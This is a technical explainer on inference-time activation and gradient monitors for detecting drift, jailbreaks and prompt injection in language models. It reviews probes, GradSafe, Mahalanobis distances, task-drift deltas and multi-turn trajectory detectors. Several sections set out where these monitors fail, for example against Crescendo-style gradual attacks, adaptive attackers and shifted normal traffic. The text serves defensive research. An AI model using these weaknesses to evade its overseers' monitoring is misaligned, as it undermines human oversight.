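# Monitoring Activations and Gradients During Inference to Detect Drift and Adversarial Inputs

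## What a monitor reads during inference and how its alarms are scored

Activation and gradient monitors are safety checks that examine a neural network's internal values while it answers, rather than the text or label it produces. They compare those values with a stored record of earlier inputs and raise an alarm when the result crosses a limit. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) list such checks as "inner state detection" in *SoK*, a review of 272 studies on language model security, alongside methods that screen prompts and replies. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their findings informed the monitors Google DeepMind now runs on user-facing versions of Gemini, its main language model.

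### Activations

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of learned numbers (the parameters, or weights) and applies a simple nonlinear function. A forward pass is one run through the stack, and a layer's activation is the vector it computes for a given input during that pass. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has its own vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. A prompt of n tokens yields n vectors at every layer, each with thousands of entries in a large model.

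No monitor needs all of that, so its designer picks a layer, some token positions and a moment. Kramár and colleagues take the residual-stream vector of every prompt token at one fixed layer near the middle of the model. They feed these vectors to a probe, a small classifier trained with labels on a model's activations. The simplest version computes the dot product of each token's vector x with a learned direction w and averages the results:

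f = (1/n) Σ w·x

Averaging token scores weakens the signal when a harmful passage is in a long harmless document. Other designs therefore use the highest token score, or the highest average over ten consecutive tokens.

Which token positions a probe reads can matter a good deal. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, read layer 48 of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model while it wrote its responses. A probe on the latest token alone flagged 61.8% of harmful responses and 14.5% of safe ones. A probe on a rolling window of tokens flagged 91.3% of harmful responses and 1.7% of safe ones.

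In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) score the user's turns before the model writes anything. They reason that someone may read or copy harmful text as soon as it exists, and that a model with access to tools can do something irreversible in a single response. However, the monitor then has no evidence from the response, which is sometimes the only place where the harm becomes clear.

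Activations also vary for reasons unrelated to the input. A server groups requests into batches of changing size and often runs at a lower numerical precision than the one used to train the probe. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) compared activations across such configurations and found that, at full 32-bit precision, prompt activations in Llama and Qwen models were bit-for-bit identical across batch sizes. However, servers often do not run at that precision, so any baseline of normal activations has to allow for this variation.

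### Gradients

A forward pass produces activations as a by-product, but no gradient. A gradient is the vector of derivatives of a loss with respect to the network's parameters (or sometimes its input), and a loss measures how far the output is from a desired output. During training, the dataset supplies the desired output. For a classifier with output probabilities p and a label y, written as a vector with a 1 in the correct position and 0 elsewhere, the derivative of the usual cross-entropy loss with respect to the final scores is p − y. At inference there is no y, so there is no loss to differentiate until someone supplies or assumes a label.

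Designers of gradient monitors assume one. GradSafe, the detector that Sheta and colleagues tested, looks for jailbreaks, prompts that try to get a language model past its safety rules. It appends the reply "Sure" to the user's prompt x and computes the loss L of that reply. It then takes the gradient on a small set of parameters where safe and unsafe prompts differ most. The score is the cosine of the angle between this gradient and a stored vector g, the average gradient over a set of known unsafe prompts:

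S(x) = cos(∇L(x, "Sure"), g)

*Grad Detect* (Kamat, Blake and Werness, 2026) takes a similar approach with two fixed replies, "Sure" and "Unfortunately", but predicts factual errors rather than attacks. Its loss is the average negative log-probability of the reply's tokens. In both cases, the gradient describes how the parameters would have to change to make the assumed reply more or less likely, regardless of what the model would actually have written. Scores are comparable only if they are computed with the same assumed reply.

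Computing the gradient usually takes a backward pass, which applies the chain rule from the loss back through the layers. Epoch AI's *backward forward FLOP ratio* counts the operations. Each layer needs one matrix multiplication in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, one for the derivatives of its own weights and one to pass the derivative to the layer below. The first layer has no layer below it, so it needs only one in the backward pass. In a deep network, a backward pass therefore takes about twice as many operations as a forward pass, though the ratio can range from one to three. The upper end of that range comes from updating the weights, which a monitor never does.

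Measured overheads can be smaller. On a 3-billion-parameter model, Kamat and colleagues timed the forward pass at 45 milliseconds and the backward pass at 38. The backward pass is plausibly this short because their method needs derivatives for only one weight matrix per layer. The remaining steps brought the total to 92 milliseconds, or 68 when they used only the last five layers. Their appendix, however, reports two to four hours for 1,000 samples on the same type of GPU, or 7 to 14 seconds per sample. This is hard to reconcile with the millisecond timings, which are best treated as optimistic.

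The relative overhead of a backward pass depends on how much text the model writes, since every new token needs its own forward pass. *GRADE* (2026), a method for finding gaps in a model's knowledge, runs one backward pass per reasoning step and adds at most 2.6% to running time, but up to 20.9% to memory use. Stopping the backward pass early also reduces the overhead. *Follow the Gradient* (2026), which uses gradients to trace bad behaviour back to training data, confined the pass to four blocks at the top of the network and reported a 91.5% speedup, partly because this allowed larger batches. By contrast, Sheta and colleagues' scanner needs one backward pass for every user turn in a conversation.

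Checking activations adds far less computation than running a separate text monitor. Guan and colleagues estimate that a 4-billion-parameter model that reads the conversation needs about 760,000 times as many additional operations as their rolling probe. This advantage disappears if the operator has to run the text through a model again just to obtain the activations. Probes can also use less memory. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) measured 6.5 to 7.0 GB for a small Llama model with probes attached, compared with 22.8 GB when an 8-billion-parameter guard model screened the prompts first.

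### From reference set to action

Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, cite a 1969 definition of an outlier as a sample that appears to "deviate markedly" from the others. They point out that "deviate" requires a measure of distance in some chosen space, and "markedly" requires a threshold. Nearly every check follows this structure. The operator collects a reference set of normal inputs and records the model's internal values on them. A formula turns each new input into a single number, the score. If the score passes a threshold, set so that few reference inputs exceed it, the check raises an alarm that triggers some action. GradSafe stores a reference built from unsafe prompts instead of normal ones, and a probe learns from labelled examples of both, but each still needs benign inputs to set its threshold.

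An alarm can trigger a further check instead of a refusal. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. Requests that score below the lower one pass, those above the upper one count as attacks, and a full language model decides the rest. The combined system missed fewer attacks than the language model did alone, though the error bars are wide, and it sent less than 10% of requests to the language model. Guan and colleagues tried outright blocking on a model that had lost much of its safety training through later fine-tuning. Jailbreak success fell from 50.0% to 4.2%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 10.8% to 12.4%.

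### Scoring the alarms

Suppose a monitor scores ten inputs, five benign and five attacks. A higher score means a more suspicious input, and the monitor raises an alarm at 6 or above.

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | benign | benign | benign | attack | benign | attack | attack | benign | attack | attack |
| Alarm | no | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

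The detection rate, or true-positive rate (TPR), is the share of attacks that set off the alarm, here four of five, or 80%. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate (FPR), is the share of benign inputs that set it off, here one of five, or 20%. Together, the two rates form the operating point. Moving the threshold to 9 removes the false alarm but lowers detection to 40%. The share of alarms that are genuine depends on both rates and on how rare attacks are.

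AUROC is the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR as the threshold moves, so it doesn't require choosing a threshold. It equals the probability that a random attack scores above a random benign input. The table has 25 such pairs. The attack at 4 outscores three benign inputs, those at 6 and 7 outscore four each, and those at 9 and 10 outscore all five, which makes 21 of 25, or 0.84. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value below 0.5 means that attacks tend to score lower than benign inputs. Because AUROC averages over all thresholds, it can be high even when a monitor performs poorly at the one threshold it will use. *ICONIC-444* (2026), an image benchmark, warns that values above 90% do not guarantee a low false-positive rate at the threshold that matters.

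FPR95 is the share of negatives classified as positive when the threshold is set to catch 95% of positives. Papers differ on which class they treat as positive. If attacks are positive, the monitor in the table has to catch all five (95% of five rounds up), so the threshold drops to 4. The benign inputs at 5 and 8 then set off alarms, so FPR95 is 40%. If benign inputs are positive, the monitor has to accept all five of them, so only scores above 8 raise an alarm. The attacks at 4, 6 and 7 get through, so FPR95 is 60%, which here is the rate of missed attacks, not of false alarms as the name suggests.

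Both conventions are in current use. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) treats anomalies as positive, and *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) treats normal images as positive. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) criticizes papers that cite one another but switch conventions without saying so, and it reports results under both. For one detector tested on images of textures, FPR95 was 46.3% with normal images positive and 66.9% with unfamiliar images positive. On photographs of house numbers, FPR95 was instead higher with normal images positive (24.9% against 19.2%), so there is no fixed conversion between the two.

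Small test sets also add sampling error. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* gives the variance of a rate p measured on n images as p(1 − p)/n, which for its 655 images means a margin of error of up to ±3.9 percentage points. By the same formula, a false-alarm rate of 1% measured on 1,000 benign inputs has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points.

### What an alarm can mean

An alarm means that a score crossed a threshold, which different events can cause. The inputs may have drifted, meaning that they changed harmlessly, either over weeks of traffic or within one conversation. A single input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is unlike the data used to build the model or monitor, whether or not anyone meant harm. An input may also be adversarial, built to make the model misbehave, or a user may have asked for something harmful in plain words. An operator would want to refit the monitor after drift,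 investigate an attack, and refuse a plain harmful request.

Sheta and colleagues' experiments contain an example of each. They calibrated GradSafe on 183 synthetic conversations about topics such as cooking and travel, then ran it on 2,000 benign conversations sampled from WildChat, a collection of real chat logs. More than 90% of the real conversations set off the alarm. The raw logs do contain some jailbreaks, but hardly enough to explain that rate. The real conversations were messier and longer than the synthetic ones. Because the detector takes the highest score over all the turns, longer conversations have more chances to cross the threshold.

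The attacks chosen to look ordinary came from Crescendo, a method that approaches a harmful goal through a series of innocuous requests. When the detector scored one turn at a time, it could not distinguish 149 successful attacks on a Llama model from the benign WildChat conversations (AUROC 0.50). Crescendo had not been tuned against the detector, but its individual turns are mild enough that their gradients resemble those of benign turns.

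A common sign of an unfamiliar image is low softmax confidence, meaning the classifier assigns even its top class a modest probability. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) attacked image classifiers with projected gradient descent (PGD), which adjusts pixels in small steps to produce a wrong answer. Using low confidence to detect the attacked images gave AUROCs of 0.370, 0.105 and 0.023 when each pixel could change by at most 2, 4 and 8 parts in 255, respectively. The attack makes the classifier very confident in the wrong class, so at the largest setting an attacked image had lower confidence than a clean one in only 2.3% of pairs.

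The data of Sheta and colleagues include some plain requests by accident. In 51 further runs, the attack software failed and left only the original harmful objective, stated outright in a single prompt. Adding these to the 149 real attacks raised the AUROC from 0.502 to 0.586. Since AUROC is an average over the attacks, the AUROC for the 51 plain requests alone must have been about 0.83. Undisguised harm is not always this easy to distinguish. Kramár and colleagues chose cyber-attacks as their test case partly because harmful requests in that domain closely resemble the everyday questions of people defending their own systems. A check for unusualness is poorly suited to such a domain, which is a reason to train on labels instead.

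The size of a score does not show which of these events occurred. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tested several detectors fitted to CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The scores for each kind of unusual image were clearly separate from those for normal images, but the scores for the different kinds overlapped heavily. Images altered by the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step attack, scored closer to normal images than pictures of butterflies or handwritten digits did.

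### Why OOD benchmarks do not settle the adversarial question

A typical OOD benchmark fits a detector to one image collection, such as CIFAR-10, and tests it on others, such as SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Unlike those test images, an adversarial input is made with the classifier or detector in mind. The attacker usually starts from a normal image and changes it as little as possible, so the result can lie very near the reference data.

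*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that detectors built on a classifier's features test whether an input produces atypical internal values, not whether it comes from another distribution. Only a few feature dimensions separate any given kind of outlier from normal data, and those dimensions differ between kinds of outlier. A distance that detects images of house numbers may therefore measure the wrong dimensions for an attack.

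Some earlier work counted adversarial images as OOD, a practice that *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) criticises. That paper also cites evidence that attacks on either normal or OOD images badly degrade detection, so an attacker could disguise a strange input or make an ordinary one set off the alarm. *TERMon* (2026), a monitor for small devices, was tested on both OOD and adversarial inputs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. It caught 4.9% of the house-number images. Its detection rates for FGSM and PGD differed, but it missed most attacks, and the paper claims no adversarial robustness. Even a good result on those two attacks would not show how the monitor performs in an adaptive test, where the attacker builds inputs with knowledge of the detector.

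## Measuring how far one input's activations depart from normal

To detect unusual activations, most methods compare an input's activations with those the operator has stored from earlier, normal inputs. Others compare them with the same model's activations from just before it read a document or the user's latest message, or track how one input's activations change from layer to layer. All of these methods score a single input or conversation. Detecting a change in a whole stream of traffic requires other statistics, because the stream can change without any single input looking unusual.

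### Against stored normal activations

An early version of this comparison recorded only whether each neuron was on or off. Many image classifiers pass a layer's values through a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero, so each neuron is either positive (on) or zero (off). A layer of 40 neurons then gives a pattern of 40 ones and zeros. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, ran the training images through a trained classifier again and stored the pattern of each correctly classified image by class. When the classifier assigns a new image to a class, the monitor gives a warning if the image's pattern is not stored for that class. A scooter labelled as a car might set off such a warning.

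Requiring an exact match is too strict, because 40 neurons allow about a trillion patterns and the training images produce only a tiny fraction of them. The monitor therefore also accepts patterns that differ from a stored one in at most γ positions, a count known as the Hamming distance. With γ = 2, each stored pattern has 820 such neighbours, 40 that differ in one position and 780 that differ in two. Cheng and colleagues stored the enlarged set in a binary decision diagram, a compact data structure that becomes impractical above roughly 200 neurons. For larger layers, they suggest monitoring only the neurons that most influence the predicted class.

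On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the classifier misclassified 1.19% of the validation images. The last column below can be calculated from that error rate and the other two columns.

| Tolerated distance γ | Images that set off a warning | Warnings that fell on misclassified images | Misclassified images caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | about 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | about 37% |
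| 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% | about 16% |

A warning rate of 0.6% of images is low enough for practical use, but at that setting the monitor misses about five in six of the classifier's mistakes. A second monitor, for stop signs in a set of German traffic-sign photographs, had a much higher warning rate at γ = 0, at 32.92% of images. The rate fell to 4.58% at γ = 3, where 54.54% of the warnings were for misclassified images.

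Cheng and colleagues stress that a warning is always genuine, in the sense that no training pattern lies within the tolerated distance. This is true by construction, and they expect it to help in certifying safety-critical systems. However, a new pattern is not necessarily a mistake or an attack, and the classifier was right about two-thirds of the time when an MNIST image triggered a warning at γ = 2. Cheng and colleagues did not test adversarial images. The method also ignores the size of every activation, so it would miss an attacked image whose neurons were on and off in a familiar pattern, however extreme their values. Nor does it apply directly to a transformer's residual stream, whose entries can be positive or negative and have no natural off state.

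The Mahalanobis distance uses the values themselves. The operator computes the mean μ of the reference activations and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each coordinate varies and how each pair of coordinates varies together. The score of a new activation x is

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

The inverse covariance Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to departures in directions where normal activations vary more. If all coordinates had variance 1 and were uncorrelated, D would be the ordinary distance from the mean.

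Suppose activations have only two coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9. For a point (a, b), the formula becomes D² = (a² − 1.8ab + b²)/0.19.

| Point | Ordinary distance from the mean | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2.83 | 2.05 |
| (1, −1) | 1.41 | 4.47 |

The point (1, −1) is half as far from the mean in ordinary distance but more than twice as anomalous. Each coordinate is one standard deviation from the mean, which is not unusual alone, but the two coordinates nearly always rise and fall together in the reference set, so opposite signs are rare.

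Real activations have thousands of coordinates, which makes Σ hard to estimate. With 4,096 coordinates, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and its estimate has no inverse unless the reference set contains more inputs than there are coordinates. Some designers keep only the directions in which the reference activations vary most, but the score then doesn't respond to departures along the directions they drop. Others treat the coordinates as independent, which brings the score for (1, −1) in the example back to 1.41.

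In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested the distance on language models that they had deliberately given a fault. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which they trace to Paul Christiano, is meant to flag outputs that a model has produced abnormally, without assuming what the abnormality will be. For example, a model might have learned to rely on a cue that its supervisors do not know about.

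Researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on questions that each included a character's name. The models were trained to answer truthfully if the name was Alice or one of 15 others in her group, and to follow a faulty rule of thumb if it was Bob or one of 15 others in his. The reference set contained only easy questions with four names from Alice's group, while the test set contained hard questions with twelve other names from each group. A detector therefore had to accept harder questions and new names as normal but flag cases where the model used the faulty rule. An earlier version used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could do well by flagging any prompt that did not mention Alice. With the additional names, detection scores on Mistral fell or did not improve on every task except modular addition.

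Johnston and colleagues fitted μ and Σ separately at each layer and measured how well the distance separated Bob-like from Alice-like prompts. The AUROC averaged 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama. Performance differed greatly between tasks. The following scores for individual tasks are averaged over all their detectors.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of arithmetic | 0.86 to 0.96 | 0.89 to 0.97 |
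| Populations of cities | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.804 | 0.524 |
| Natural language inference | 0.736 | 0.529 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.415 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.528 |

The detectors scored poorly on Llama for the science and hemisphere questions because the model never learned to treat the two groups of names differently, so there was no abnormal behaviour to detect. (The paper is inconsistent about whether this was also true of natural language inference.) But Llama did learn the faulty rule for populations and sentiment, and the detectors still performed at about chance. On populations, even the best combination of detector and layer, picked with hindsight, reached only 0.581.

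The normal data also shifted in the science questions. By an accident of the difficulty ranking, more than 99% of the easy questions had the answer "true" and more than 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false", so normal test inputs were very unlike the reference set. Mistral's average on the science questions was close to chance. The shift can't fully explain this, because Mistral reached 0.909 on populations, where the answers had shifted just as badly.

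A different formula would probably not have helped much. The local outlier factor compares the density of reference activations around a new point with the density around its neighbours, and it needs no covariance matrix. Its average scores were slightly higher than those of the Mahalanobis distance, at 0.846 and 0.762, but the two methods' scores had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers. Both methods worked only where the activations for the two groups of prompts were already far apart relative to their spread.

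Johnston and colleagues also tried scoring inputs by how activations affect the model's answer, rather than by where the activations lie. For each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, they estimated how much the yes-or-no answer would change if the head's average output replaced its actual output. Scores based on these effects had a correlation of only 0.60 with the Mahalanobis distance, and they sometimes did modestly better than chance where activation-based scores did not. But they did worse than activation-based scores overall, and simply joining the two sets of numbers did not improve the results.

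It is also unclear whether the detectors responded to errors in the answers. Bob's rule of thumb often gives the right answer. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.828 on questions where Alice and Bob agreed and 0.790 where they disagreed, so it did no better when the answer was wrong. Such a score can reflect a different way of answering, or only a different kind of name. An operator who wanted to catch mistakes would get many alarms on correct outputs.

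Detectors did better when they were also fitted to the unlabelled test inputs. The best of these reached 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. An operator could fit a detector to logged traffic in the same way, but only after the model had processed the anomalous inputs. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may be useful where the stakes are low, and warn that performance on a realistic task could fall to chance.

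### Against the same model moments earlier

An average over all normal activations is a rough baseline when every user asks for something different. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in a web page, document or email that the model reads on a user's behalf. The user's own request comes first, so a monitor can get a better baseline by recording the model's activations before the untrusted text arrives. *Get my drift?* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2024) calls any departure from the user's request "task drift". This drift occurs within one input, and it counts even if the hidden instruction is harmless, because text that a model reads as data should never direct what it does.

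Their method runs the model twice. The first run contains only the user's request, and the second contains the request followed by the external text. Each time, a fixed template asks the model to list the requests that it is about to carry out, and the monitor takes the activation a of the last token before any answer. The activation delta is the difference:

Δ = a(request + external text) − a(request)

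A clean document also changes the activation, so the length of Δ alone would be a poor signal. Abdelnabi and colleagues instead trained a logistic regression classifier on Δ to separate clean texts from texts with an inserted instruction. The training instructions were ordinary, such as trivia questions and language exercises. The test set used jailbreaks, malicious requests and coding tasks, all of which were absent from the training data.

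At a well-chosen layer, the AUROC was at least 0.99 on each of six language models. For Mistral 7B, it rose from 0.701 at the bottom layer to 0.999 at layer 23. The best layer was not always near the top. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, the AUROC peaked at 0.994 and fell to 0.933 by the last layer. In a test on one model, training on 5% of the examples (about 40,000) still gave an AUROC of 0.9986.

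Abdelnabi and colleagues tested whether the classifier might only be detecting an abrupt change of subject by inserting a second question about the same paragraph that the user had asked about. They reported AUROCs of 0.98 or more at every layer tested, but the paper lists the same five figures for a different experiment, so one of the two sets may be a copying error. A harder comparison, whose figures are not duplicated, used clean texts that contained the same questions as the poisoned ones, but as ordinary prose ("you may be wondering...") instead of as commands. The lower layers scored only 0.618 and 0.577, while those from the middle upwards scored 0.989 or higher. This is good evidence that the middle and upper layers carry information about whether a sentence works as an instruction, beyond its topic or the words in it.

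The classifier's performance fell on a private collection of about 13,000 examples that included longer documents, other languages, code, application data and subtler injections. It scored 0.934 without retraining, compared with 0.728 for Prompt Guard, an open text classifier, and 0.959 for a proprietary text classifier that had trained on similar data. Retraining the classifier on such data raised its score to 0.989.

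These figures are AUROCs, so they don't give the detection rate at a particular false-alarm rate. If the scores of clean and poisoned texts followed two normal curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.934 would mean catching about 69% of injections at a 5% false-alarm rate and about 42% at a 1% rate. The AUROC of 0.989 after retraining would mean catching about 94% and 82%. Actual scores may not follow such curves, but the drop from 0.989 to 0.934 is larger in practice than it looks.

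The delta doesn't show whether an attack worked. In a variant of the method that measures a learned distance between the two states, the distances were about the same for injections the model followed as for those it ignored. Abdelnabi and colleagues see this as an advantage, because it is easier to detect that a model has registered an instruction than to predict whether it will comply. But the detector could also raise unwanted alarms on the legitimate instructions that fill manuals and work emails, and an operator would have to find out how often this happens. The method is also weaker on long injected passages. On some models, jailbreaks many sentences long had smaller distances than short commands, possibly because the contrast between data and instruction was less sharp.

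Later papers extend the comparison to whole conversations. *NeuroFilter* (2026), which aims to stop language model agents from leaking private information, defines "activation velocity" as the change in activation when the latest message is added to the conversation. This measure is meant to catch attacks that split a forbidden request into harmless-looking parts. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) studies similar changes in agents that use tools. It tests them on several independent injection benchmarks, but with only ten harmful and ten benign runs in each. With so few runs, an AUROC of 0.90 would have a standard error of about 0.07, which is too large to tell a good detector from a mediocre one.

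### Across layers and turns

A monitor can also track how an input's position changes from layer to layer. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses which stored prompts are a new prompt's neighbours, and how those neighbours change with depth. The paper proposes this method because an attacker who knows which layer a single-layer check uses can optimise against it, and because such checks tend to score harmless prompts with alarming words ("What is Harry Potter's criminal history?") as attacks.

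The method keeps a fixed bank of prompts. At each layer, it finds the benign prompts nearest to the new one and records their ranks, which gives one sequence of ranks per prompt. An isolation forest then scores the sequence. This standard outlier detector splits the data at random and treats a point as anomalous if it takes few splits to isolate. The method fits the forest only to sequences from benign prompts, so it needs no examples of jailbreaks, although it does need known harmful requests as reference points.

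Zhang and colleagues expect a benign prompt to stay near other benign prompts in every layer. A jailbreak usually starts from a harmful request, which the attacker then disguises. They expect it to lie near harmful requests in the early layers and move towards benign ones in later layers, as the disguise takes effect and the model comes closer to complying. If they are right, a successful jailbreak ends in a normal position and only its path through the layers is unusual, so a check on one late layer would miss it.

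On Llama 2 7B, the method caught 95% of jailbreaks with a false-alarm rate of 5% on ordinary benign prompts and 2% on harmless prompts containing alarming words. Its AUROC averaged 0.94 across ten kinds of attack, with a standard deviation of about 0.015. Compared with seven existing detectors, it had the highest AUROC in 31 of the 40 combinations of four models and ten attacks. The 2% false-alarm rate is more informative than the 5% rate because the prompts with alarming words were chosen to be difficult. The ordinary prompts all came from Dolly 15K, a collection of written instructions that is much tidier than real chat traffic, so the 5% rate may not hold in use.

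Conversations offer a longer path to follow, since multi-turn attacks such as Crescendo unfold over several messages. Kulkarni (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Detection*, feeds the model the whole conversation up to each user message and takes the activation vₜ of the last token at a layer in the middle or later part of the network. Five numbers then describe the path up to turn t:

- the length of the latest step, ‖vₜ − vₜ₋₁‖
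- the cosine of the angle between vₜ and vₜ₋₁
- the total length of all steps so far
- the latest step length minus the one before
- the average step length

Suppose that activations have two coordinates and that three successive messages give (1, 0), (4, 4) and (4, 1). The steps have lengths 5 and 3, so the total is 8, the average is 4 and the change in step length is −2. The cosine between the last two activations is about 0.86. The activations end about 3.2 from their starting point, much less than the total distance they moved. Kulkarni hypothesizes that attackers cause this sort of movement as they go from building trust to steering to making the harmful request. The direction differs from attack to attack, but the total distance is supposed to be large, a property Kulkarni calls "adversarial restlessness".

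A classifier made of many small decision trees takes the full activation and the five numbers, and estimates the probability of an attack at each turn. A conversation triggers an alarm if the estimate exceeds 0.5 at any turn. The training conversations came from another language model, and each turn was labelled benign, "pivoting" (steering towards the goal) or adversarial. The false-alarm rate was 0.5 to 2% with labels for each turn, compared with 50 to 59% with a single label per conversation.

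On 797 new synthetic conversations, a classifier that used only the current activation of a Gemma model caught 76.2% of attacks. Adding the five numbers raised this to 93.8%, with false alarms at 3.5%. Results were similar for three other models, but each model needed its own classifier. When Kulkarni trained a classifier on one model's five numbers and applied it to another's, the average F1 score (which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct) was about 50%, near random. In the original conversations, which averaged about two steering turns, 22 to 26% of attacks set off an alarm before the first openly adversarial message. The share rose to 66 to 83% with almost seven steering turns.

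When trained only on synthetic data, the same approach wrongly flagged 99.1% of benign chats from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real users' conversations with chatbots. Kulkarni then trained on a mixture of synthetic conversations, LMSYS chats and SafeDialBench, a benchmark of multi-turn attacks. On new conversations from the same three sources, the best result was 89.4% detection at a false-alarm rate of 2.4%.

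Detection on the LMSYS part was only 47 to 71%, and the better results on the other two sources raise the average. The LMSYS labels also come from an automatic moderation filter that checks each message separately, so an "attack" there may be a single crude request instead of gradual steering. Most importantly, every source in the test was also in the training mixture. Without the benign LMSYS chats in training, false alarms went back to 100%, and without SafeDialBench, the classifier caught none of its attacks. The 2.4% figure is an estimate for traffic that resembles the training data. A company with a different kind of user would need its own labelled conversations.

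The path may also contribute little by itself. On synthetic data, a classifier given only the five numbers caught 89.6% of attacks, but in Kulkarni's ablations such classifiers raised false alarms on 57 to 74% of benign conversations. Only using the full activation lowered that rate to a usable level. Long paths seem to be common in benign conversations too, plausibly because people change the subject.

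Another problem with total path length is that it can only grow as a conversation continues, so a classifier may use it as a substitute for the number of turns. This happened in *PsychoPass*, where Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) generated 7,525 attacks with Crescendo and tried to predict which would succeed from the shape of the conversation. They traced each conversation's path through text embeddings, which a separate encoder computes from the wording, rather than through the attacked model's activations. The classifier's AUROC was 0.991 and stayed there when they removed the turn count from the inputs, because path length took its place. Successful attacks stopped after 3.3 turns on average, while failed ones always ran to the limit of eight, so the classifier only had to recognise long conversations.

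Ozmen and Majumdar then cut the conversations to six turns each, and AUROC on the remaining 2,926 fell to 0.65–0.70. The shape of a path still carried some information, but 68 to 71% of the attacks that the classifier predicted would succeed failed. Their task was to separate successful attacks from failed ones, while Kulkarni's was to separate attacks from benign chats, so the size of the drop does not carry over to Kulkarni's results. The risk that a score partly reflects conversation length does. Kulkarni left out the turn number because it encouraged the classifier to rely on length, and leaving it out slightly improved detection. However, Kulkarni kept the total path length, and the paper's stated control for length, a cap of 4,096 tokens per conversation, does not give attacks and benign chats the same number of turns. Ozmen and Majumdar recommend reporting results both with and without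 equal lengths, which would be a sensible minimum for any score based on a path.

### How the choice of normal data changes the result

Kulkarni's false alarms on real chats may have occurred because the scores of attacks and benign inputs overlap, in which case no threshold will help, or because the scores are well separated but the threshold is in the wrong place. An informal 2026 audit of two audio-deepfake detectors distinguished between these possibilities by scoring the same monitors against different sets of normal data.

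The detectors, AASIST and SSL-AASIST, classify a few seconds of speech as genuine or fake. AASIST has about 300,000 parameters and SSL-AASIST about 318 million, most of them in a speech encoder pretrained on a large collection of recordings. The auditor attacked both with projected gradient descent (PGD), the stepwise method described earlier, applied to sound instead of pixels. The attack changed AASIST's classification of 91.9% of the clips, while random noise of the same energy changed it for 0.09%. The monitors measured the Mahalanobis distance at several points in each network, with separate statistics for genuine and fake speech.

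Normal data should include some altered recordings as well as untouched ones, because a monitor in use would also receive clips that someone had compressed or resampled for ordinary reasons, and it should let these through. The auditor therefore assembled 13,685 benign clips altered by MP3 compression, resampling or random noise. The table compares the most useful monitoring point in each network.

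| Measure | AASIST | SSL-AASIST |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, attacks against untouched clips | 0.987 | 0.823 |
| AUROC, attacks against processed benign clips | 0.851 | 0.920 |
| False alarms on processed benign clips, with the threshold set on untouched clips | 73% | 2.5% |

The AASIST monitor looks nearly perfect against untouched clips and clearly better than the SSL-AASIST monitor, but the SSL-AASIST monitor does better against processed clips. A designer who tested only on untouched clips would therefore have chosen the wrong monitor, although the exact gap between the two is uncertain because the SSL-AASIST figures come from a single run.

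The 73% false-alarm rate also understates the AASIST monitor's usefulness, because the threshold was set on clean recordings. Ordinary processing moves benign clips away from the clean reference set, and most of them cross that threshold. Attacked clips usually move further, so the AUROC remains at 0.851. Setting the threshold on processed clips corrects the problem. With false alarms held at 5%, the monitor caught 60.8% of attacks when MP3-compressed clips served as the normal data, 60.1% with resampled clips, and 54.8% with noisy clips. Allowing 10% false alarms on the MP3 clips raised detection to 69.2%.

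A new threshold helps a monitor only if attacks still score higher than the benign inputs the system receives, whether that system is a 32-billion-parameter language model or a small audio classifier. The audit's figure of about 61% was also measured under favourable conditions. Every clip began as a studio-quality recording, and even the processed clips had no background noise, room echo or poor phone connection. Real calls would probably lie further from the reference set, and keeping false alarms on them at 5% would then mean missing more attacks.

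## Drift alarms over a stream of inputs

By combining scores from many inputs, a drift alarm can detect a shift too small to identify from any single input. Suppose a monitor gives benign inputs scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If the mean rises by 0.2, the same threshold flags about 1.7%, and a random input from after the shift scores higher than one from before it only 56% of the time.

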